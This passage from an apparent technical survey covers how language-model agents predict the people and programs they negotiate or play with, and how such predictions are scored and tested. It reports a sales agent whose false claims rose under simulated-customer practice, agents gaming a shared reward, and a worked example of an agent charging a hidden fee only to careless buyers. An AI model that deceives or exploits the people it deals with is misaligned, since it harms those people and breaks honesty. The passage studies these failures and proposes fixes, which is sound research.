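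In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game played through text, a model called Luna trained against simple programs, then played 80 games against eight language models using a handbook from that training. It won 50 after training against all four programs. After training against only one, it won 63, 44, 23 or 19, depending on the program. A developer who knew which program was the best training opponent would use only that one, but a developer who picked one at random would average about 37 wins. In one of the worst cases, Luna had won its last 20 training games with a strategy that beat that program but was useless against other opponents.

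In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a case where variety didn't help. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to phone potential car buyers and persuade them to accept further contact on the messaging service WeChat. The model first imitated about 50,000 real sales calls, then practised with simulated customers. In the final test, GPT-5.5 played 500 new customers, each of whom received three separate calls.

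| Training after imitation | Customers who agreed at least once | Rate of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 2.5% |
| One fixed customer model, from the same model family | 78.8% | 13.5% |
| One fixed customer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 9.9% |
| Three fixed customer models | 64.2% | 8.5% |
| A customer model that also kept learning | 89.6% | 8.5% |

Wang and colleagues suspect that lessons from the three fixed customers interfered with each other. Those customers, all capable models, also varied much less than 96 cooks ranging from novice to expert. The learning customer, by contrast, changed gradually, and the sales agent sometimes practised with earlier versions of it. The researchers rewarded this customer for realistic behaviour rather than for agreeing.

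An agent trained against one counterpart can do much worse with another, as a second task showed. Two agents had to agree on how to divide books, hats and balls. The 9-billion-parameter models trained against one fixed counterpart reached agreement with it in 86% to 90% of games, but with copies of themselves in only 46% to 56%. Agents trained alongside a learning partner agreed with their own copies in about 71% of games.

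### Inferring the counterpart's type separately

A developer can use a separate module to estimate the counterpart's type and have the agent choose a response based on that estimate, instead of relying on a single model to do both.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) trained a small Qwen model to predict how likely its opponent was to choose each of two hiding places in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. When the prompt stated the opponent's type and settings, the predictions were typically off by about 11 percentage points. When the model had only past moves to work from, they were off by about 23 points. More training that always named the type barely reduced that second error, but leaving the type out of half the examples cut it to about 18 points.

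GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness. It chose the best action 67% of the time, and 96% when the researchers told it what its opponent believed, though the test covered only 54 decisions. Asking it to write out the opponent's beliefs itself didn't reliably help.

A specialised module can identify a counterpart's type very accurately if it was trained to recognise that type. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise four strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat. Its accuracy was 98% when players made errors in at most 5% of moves, as in its training, but fell to 81% when they made errors in 20% of moves. A classifier trained on only four strategies will also label a player who follows a fifth as one of those four, unless its designer adds a "none of these" option.

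### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | An accurate description of the counterpart | The model ignores the description or reacts too strongly to it |
| Human data | Many records of similar people in similar situations | The agent copies people's mistakes, or meets situations missing from the records |
| Varied partners | A realistic simulation, with partners that differ in goals as well as skill | The agent misreads goals and tactics that no training partner had |
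| A separate module for types | A good list of types and several observations of the counterpart | The module forces an unfamiliar counterpart into a familiar type, or has too little to go on |

A separate module for predicting a counterpart's behavior can learn almost nothing from a buyer who sends one message about a bicycle. The seller's agent would gain more from records of how buyers behave after calling an offer final. The module is more useful with a supplier that sends an order every week, because the agent can check each prediction against the next order.

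Developers can also combine methods, as Bakhtin and colleagues did when they used human data to define several types of player. When a language model learns to negotiate by trial and error, developers could similarly penalise it for departing from a model of human bargaining. Wang and colleagues penalised their sales agent for moving too far from its starting point, a model trained on real calls. But such a penalty preserves bad human habits as well as good ones, so it matters which records the starting model is trained on.

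### Better predictions make exploitation easier

Both players in Overcooked receive the same points, so an agent that foresees its partner's mistake can only use this to help. A buyer or seller who foresees the other's mistake can profit from it at the other's expense.

Suppose an agent earns $20 on each bicycle it sells and could add a $15 fee at the last moment. Careful buyers notice the fee and leave, while careless buyers pay it. If 30% of buyers are careless and the agent can't identify them, charging everyone the fee earns an average of only $10.50 per buyer, so leaving the fee off is more profitable. If the agent can identify the careless buyers, it can charge only them the fee and earn an average of $24.50 per buyer. A developer who rewards profit alone and improves the agent's predictions may therefore unintentionally teach it to cheat the people least likely to notice.

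In the telesales experiment, the model that had only imitated real calls had a false-claim rate of 2.5%, and every kind of practice with simulated customers raised that rate. The false claims may have been errors rather than deliberate deception. But the reward depended mostly on the outcome of the call, so the agent had little reason to avoid a falsehood that worked.

A developer can remove the incentive by subtracting the buyer's loss from the agent's reward. The $15 fee then adds nothing to the reward when a buyer pays it, and the agent still loses the sale when a buyer notices it. The agent could use its prediction to repeat the total price to buyers who seem likely to miss the fee.

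The developer also has to measure that loss independently of how the simulated buyer responds. When Wang and colleagues gave the sales agent and the customer model a shared reward, the two settled into patterns that raised their joint score without real progress. In the final test, only 38% of customers agreed at least once, and the rate of false claims rose to 23.9%. In the bicycle sale, the developer could compare the amount charged with the price the buyer had agreed to.

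## Checking an agent's assumptions about its counterparts

An agent can score well with wrong assumptions about its counterparts, as self-play agents did in Overcooked once people had learned to work around the agents' habits. A developer therefore has to test the agent's assumptions separately from its score. The simplest test is to have the agent predict what a counterpart will do, then compare the prediction with what the counterpart does.

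### Scoring a forecast

Suppose people pick the better of two options 75% of the time. An agent that overestimates people's rationality, as language models did in the experiments with gambles, might forecast 95%. Counting correct guesses won't expose the error, because with either forecast the agent would guess the better option and be right 75% of the time. Wright and Leyton-Brown reject this measure because it depends only on which action has the highest predicted probability.

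The log score for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the option the person picked, so a lower score is better. If the agent gives the better option a probability of 95%, it scores 0.05 when the person picks that option and 3.00 when the person picks the worse one, to which it gave only 5%. If the person picks the better option 75% of the time, the average score is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 3.00 = 0.79.

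| Forecast for the better option | Loss if the person picks it | Loss if the person doesn't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 75% (correct) | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.79 |

The overconfident forecast does worse than a coin-flip forecast. It would also do worse in the sure-6 game, where an agent that forecasts 95% lets the counterpart decide and earns 2.5 on average, while an agent that expects a coin flip takes the 6. In this example, a developer needs to observe about 50 choices before the gap between the 95% forecast and the correct one exceeds two standard errors.

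*How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) explains how log scores can mislead a developer who is comparing models. If a model gives an action zero probability and even one person takes it, the average loss is infinite. In the paper's example, 100 people choose among three actions and split 1, 19 and 80. A model that predicted 0%, 20% and 80% gets the same infinite loss as one that predicted everybody would take the second action. The best possible score also varies with the data. A forecast of 60% has a loss of 0.67 when exactly 60% of people choose the option, but a lower loss of 0.55 when 90% do, even though the forecast is then less accurate.

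d'Eon and colleagues accept log scores for training a model but recommend squared error for judging it. Squared error adds up the squared differences between the predicted and observed shares. It gives the two models in their example 0.0002 and 1.30, and a perfect prediction always scores 0.

Squared error isn't always better for an agent, though. It ranks the 95% forecast (0.08) ahead of the coin flip (0.125), which is the wrong order for the sure-6 game. It also requires many people in the same situation, and an agent that bargains rarely meets the same situation twice. The developer can keep the log score and avoid infinite losses by giving every move a probability of at least, say, 1%. d'Eon and colleagues object that such a floor changes the theory under test. That matters to an economist evaluating Nash equilibrium, but an agent shouldn't treat any possible move as impossible anyway.

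### Opponents whose level is known

A developer can test an agent's assumptions against programmed opponents, because the developer knows in advance how they reason. Real people's choices don't show for certain how they reasoned. The test works only if each level of reasoning leads to a different action, a condition that Zhang and Sarkar call level-k distinguishability.

In some familiar games, a player's move doesn't reveal how many steps the player reasoned. Suppose two players each claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-0 player claims some bundle, and a level-1 player claims everything else. A level-2 player claims what the level-1 player left, which is the level-0 player's bundle again, so nobody can tell from that claim whether the player reasoned two steps or none.

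Zhang and Sarkar's ring game avoids this problem and also shows whether a model is merely continuing a pattern. Each player names a number from 1 to 20 and earns that number, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour, plus 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour. Level-0 players name 20, so players at levels 1, 2 and 3 name 17, 14 and 11. At level 4, a model that merely continues the pattern will name 8 and earn 18, including the bonus of 10. Naming 18 would earn 21, because 18 is 7 above the right neighbour's 11.

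In the other three games, a model can get at least as far as level 9 by adding or subtracting a constant, so good results there are weaker evidence of reasoning. When they knew the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro did about as well in the ring game as in the others, which suggests that they worked through the payoffs. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy fell from about 88% in the other games to 71% in the ring game, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from about 50% to 41%, so some of their success in the other games may have come from continuing a pattern.

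Claude Sonnet 4.6's tendency to stop one step short is harder to interpret. Zhang and Sarkar described opponents up to level 3 in ordinary words, such as "a deeply strategic thinker", but stated the level as a number from level 4 up. Sonnet's answers began to fall short around where the wording changed, so it may have misread the new description instead of reaching a limit. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. A developer could separate them by using both kinds of description at every level.

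Repeating a prompt 20 times doesn't produce 20 independent pieces of evidence, because each answer responds to the same text. When Zhang and Sarkar allowed for this, their margins of error for the four models typically became about four times as wide.

### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

A developer can also test an agent by changing one thing and checking whether its forecasts change as they should.

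One such test shows the agent the same record of behaviour twice, labelled once as a person's and once as an AI's. The label can reasonably affect the first forecast. Suppose the agent gives a person a 50% chance of being the careful type from the sure-6 game and an AI a 90% chance, and assumes that anyone who isn't careful chooses at random. After nine good choices and one bad one, Bayes' rule raises these figures to 97.5% and 99.7%, so the gap should shrink from 40 points to about 2. If it stays near 40, the agent is still relying on the label instead of the behaviour. Kim's guessing-game experiment varied the label but didn't show the models any of their opponents' moves, so it couldn't measure this.

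A developer can also test the agent by restating every price in cents, which should leave its forecasts unchanged. Because lambda has units, the agent has to convert it too, for example from 0.05 for each dollar to 0.0005 for each cent. If it leaves lambda at 0.05, it will predict that a buyer practically never makes a $5 mistake, when the correct probability is 44%.

Real changes in payoffs need a separate test, because they should often change the agent's forecasts. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2026 study by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing the standard strategy of a well-known game after the researchers changed its payoffs and moved its equilibrium. An agent that ignored payoffs would pass the test with cents but fail this one. Only data from people can show how much more careful they become when the developer raises the stakes.

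Rewording the game is the hardest change to make without changing something else. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described their bluffing game in three ways, GPT-4o-mini bluffed far less under one description than under the other two. But only that description contained the word "bluff" and an example of one. The other two also restated the range of legal claims in every round, which may have drawn attention to the room for exaggeration. The researchers would have to vary these features one at a time to learn which mattered.

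### Comparing stated beliefs with actions

Before choosing a move, a language model often writes down what it expects its opponent to do. Zhang and Sarkar compared these expectations with the models' choices in 3,200 trials per model. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the reasoning and copied out the move that the player expected from its opponent. It didn't see the opponent's description or the player's actual move, so neither could influence its reading.

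The researchers then worked out one level from the model's prediction about its opponent and another from the model's own action. In the modified 11–20 game, a model that predicts its opponent will ask for 60 is predicting a level-5 player, and the best response is 58, the level-6 request. If the model asks for 58, its action matches its prediction. If it asks for 60, it is responding as if its opponent were level 4, not the level 5 it predicted.

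When the models knew the opponent's level, their beliefs and actions agreed closely at every depth up to ten. This helps to locate Sonnet's error. It acted on the belief it stated, but it had stopped reasoning one step too early when it formed that belief.

When the models had only past moves to learn from, their beliefs and actions no longer matched if those moves contained many errors. If the moves contained few errors, beliefs and actions matched except against opponents at the lowest and highest levels of reasoning. The models correctly described an opponent who chose at random, but then reasoned several steps too far. At the highest levels, the mismatch came partly from the models' safe request for 70 against level-9 opponents in the modified 11–20 game, which wasn't necessarily a mistake.

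Models that saw only past moves were also right more often when they wrote that the opponent was thinking about their own choice. Sonnet did so in 6% of trials, and was right in 40% of those and 19% of the rest. DeepSeek v4 Pro did so in 66% of trials, and was right in 21% of those and 10% of the rest. The models may have written such sentences mainly in the easier trials, so these results don't show that telling a model to write them would double its accuracy.

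The close agreement is probably somewhat exaggerated. The comparison leaves out trials in which the belief or the action matched no single level, and confused reasoning is more likely to produce such trials. The judge also belongs to the same model family as Sonnet.

An agent's choices can reveal a belief it hasn't written down. In the sure-6 game, a developer can vary the sure amount to see when the agent switches to taking it. An agent that puts the chance of a slip at 5% expects 8.5 from letting the counterpart decide, so it should refuse any smaller sure amount. If it accepts a sure amount as low as 4, either it is acting as if the chance were 20% or it dislikes risk. To find out which, the developer can replace the counterpart with a lottery that the agent knows has a 5% chance of a loss. If the agent still accepts 4, it dislikes risk.

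### How one set of tests went wrong

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's work on bluffing shows how a test can measure something other than the model. The first version of their paper, released in March 2026, used data from 1,855 games among seven models. They later checked it against the raw transcripts and withdrew or reversed most of its main findings.

The worst problem was a limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) on each answer. Some reasoning models used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty or unfinished answer. The program that read the answers then filled in a fixed move without reporting it. In the bluffing game, it recorded the lowest possible claim, which can never be a bluff. It did this in 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns and 86% of GPT-5-mini's.

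In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the program recorded empty answers as defections, and 78% of Kimi K2's moves were empty answers. The first version had attributed "strategic defection timing" and a lambda of 1.10 to Kimi K2. In an auction, the program replaced empty answers with the equilibrium bid, so a model that didn't answer seemed to play perfectly. These substitutions also distorted the ratings of the models that did answer, because they had won games against opponents whose moves the program had filled in.

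The equilibrium target was also wrong. The first version calculated it using payoffs that differed from the actual game's, which gave a bluffing rate of 34% for players with a 1, 2 or 3. In the actual game, a player gains 4 by challenging a bluff and loses 2 by challenging an honest claim. Challenging therefore breaks even when a third of claims are bluffs, since 4 × 1/3 = 2 × 2/3. In the corrected equilibrium, players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and the rest never do, so the bluffing rate is two thirds among players with a 1, 2 or 3 and one third among all players.

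A simple check would have caught this error. A player facing the first version's strategy could have gained about 1.05 points a round by switching to a different one, so the strategy wasn't an equilibrium.

The two errors happened to support each other. The first version reported that bluffing settled within 4% of the target. In the last two rounds, the recorded bluffing rate for players with low numbers was indeed 34.4%, but only because the fixed moves pulled it down from 51.5% among real answers.

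Pechon-Elkins and Chun then tested how well different models of behaviour predicted whether a player with a low number would bluff. They fitted each one to 70% of the games and scored it on the rest. The table gives the average log loss for the five language models with enough real answers. Always predicting a 50% chance of a bluff would score 0.693.

| Model | How often it bluffed | Loss, its own fitted rate | Loss, equilibrium rate of two thirds | Loss, quantal response | Lambda, with 95% range |
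|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 0.620 | 0.615 | 0.693 | 0.53 (0.47–0.58) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.608 | 0.611 | 0.680 | 0.77 (0.70–0.86) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 0.650 | 0.644 | 0.691 | 0.62 (0.56–0.68) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 0.605 | 0.899 | 0.693 | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 0.363 | 1.020 | 0.693 | 1.11 (0.93–1.31) |

The fitted rate is a single number that involves no reasoning about the opponent, yet it beat quantal response for every model. The equilibrium rate did about as well only for the three models that happened to bluff about two thirds of the time. Even those three didn't bluff as the equilibrium prescribes. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 50% of the time with a 1 and 88% with a 3, although a player with a 3 should never bluff.

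Lambda here summarises how closely choices followed a payoff formula, so it doesn't measure rationality. GPT-4o-mini, for example, has the highest lambda but bluffs at a rate furthest from the equilibrium. Lambda also depends on which choices are fitted. The lambdas in the table come from the full range of claims. When the researchers looked only at whether a player bluffed, the fitted lambda fell to about zero for almost every model, though the games were the same. The payoff formula comes from the first version and doesn't match the real game, and the estimates also rely on fixed assumptions about what each model believed.

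Two other findings in the first version were unsupported. It had reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at bluffing and skill at predicting a partner's confidence, which suggested that models had to trade one for the other. Only four models had valid data on both, and their correlation was −0.36, with a margin of error from −0.96 to +0.85. The first version had also reported that rewording the bluffing game stopped two models from bluffing altogether. The records of the reworded games had an empty field, which the analysis counted as zero bluffs. The corrected figures show GPT-4o-mini bluffing far more after rewording and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changing.

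A developer can avoid most of these errors by keeping every raw answer, comparing it with the recorded move and marking missing answers as missing. These checks also matter once an agent is in use. If the selling agent's software records an unreadable reply as a refusal, the agent will overestimate how tough buyers are.

### Noticing during use that no type fits

Even a well-tested agent will meet counterparts unlike any in its tests. Bayesian updating alone doesn't reveal such a counterpart, because it only compares the types the agent already considers. Suppose those are the careful and random types, and a counterpart picks the option that is worse for itself in 18 of 20 choices. The agent becomes almost certain that the counterpart is random. But a random player would pick the worse option that often in only about one of every 5,000 sets of 20 choices, so the counterpart is almost certainly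 neither type.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) gives an example in which such an agent never recovers. The agent has to choose the same action as a counterpart who alternates left, right, left, right. The only type on its list alternates right, left, right, left. The agent therefore picks the opposite action every time but keeps expecting to match on the next move.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test that an agent can run during an interaction. It asks whether one model, or the agent's current mixture of types, could plausibly have produced the counterpart's moves:

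1. Before each move, the agent records the probability that its model gives to every possible action.
2. It uses the model to generate many imaginary sequences of moves.
3. It scores the real sequence and the imaginary ones by how well they fit the recorded probabilities.
4. It rejects the model if the real score would be very unusual among the imaginary ones, for example if its p-value is below 1%.

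Counting how often the counterpart took each action isn't enough to check a model of it, because the model's predictions may change from move to move. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's simulations, a score based only on such counts could hardly distinguish one random behaviour from another. Combinations that included other scores were usually right almost 100% of the time, with up to 20 possible actions. The test needed only about 50 imaginary sequences and took less than a hundredth of a second per move. However, each simulation lasted 10,000 rounds, so a test that took 100 rounds to notice a wrong model would still have been right 99% of the time. An agent selling a bicycle may get only three messages from a buyer, which may be too few to reveal a wrong model.

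The test was less accurate against counterparts who reacted to the agent. It often failed to reject a wrong model because the agent's choices never led to a situation in which the model and the counterpart would have acted differently. Accuracy improved when the agent acted at random and saw more of the counterpart's behaviour. The selling agent has the same problem if it accepts every final offer, because it never sees what buyers do after a refusal. It could refuse a small share of offers to find out, but each refusal risks losing the $20 gain over the dealer's price.

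An agent that checks its model after every move will sometimes reject a correct one by chance, so it should act only if the rejection persists. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, suggests changing the model at that point. The agent can try a new set of types or learn a model directly from the counterpart's moves. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* recommends including a learned model among the types from the start, because if that model eventually becomes accurate, the agent can't keep relying on wrong types indefinitely.

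Until it has a better model, the agent can fall back on the maximin action. In the bicycle sale, this means accepting $220, since holding out would at worst gain nothing over the dealer's price. If the agent has time, it can also ask the counterpart a question or consult its user.

A wrong initial model of a counterpart can still lower an agent's payoffs after the agent has replaced it. In the 2015 simulations, the agent often identified its opponent's type within three to five rounds. The probabilities it had first assigned to each type still affected its payoffs much later, because its first moves had changed how the opponent behaved. A developer should therefore run the same agent with several sets of starting probabilities and see how much the results differ.

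### What the tests don't cover

None of these tests follows a real negotiation that lasts for weeks. Zhang and Sarkar's models made one decision per trial, and the longest games in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's data lasted 20 rounds. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's interactions were much longer but had a fixed list of actions. In a dispute over a building contract, every message is new, the parties may change their goals, and only one outcome occurs. The agent can still forecast small events, such as whether the builder will reply by Friday or lower the price in the next message, and compute log scores for those forecasts. Good scores wouldn't prove that it understands what the builder will finally accept.

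The tests also assume that the counterpart isn't trying to pass them. A counterpart who knows that the agent looks for unusual moves can keep its behaviour just inside the normal range. Alon and colleagues concede that a counterpart who reasons more deeply than the agent can plan around both the check and the fallback, though the check still limits how much that counterpart can exploit the agent. A developer could measure how exploitable the agent remains by paying skilled people to exploit it, after telling them exactly which checks it runs.

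Beliefs that an agent never writes down are the hardest to check. Even when a stated belief matches an action, the belief may have guided the action, or the agent may have chosen first and explained afterwards. Zhang and Sarkar measured only whether the two matched, and they cite research in which models acted on information that their explanations never mentioned. In a simple game, an agent's choices between sure amounts and risks can reveal one belief at a time. But in an open conversation, an agent might assume a buyer is desperate because of a spelling mistake, and neither its reasoning nor its next offer would necessarily show that assumption.
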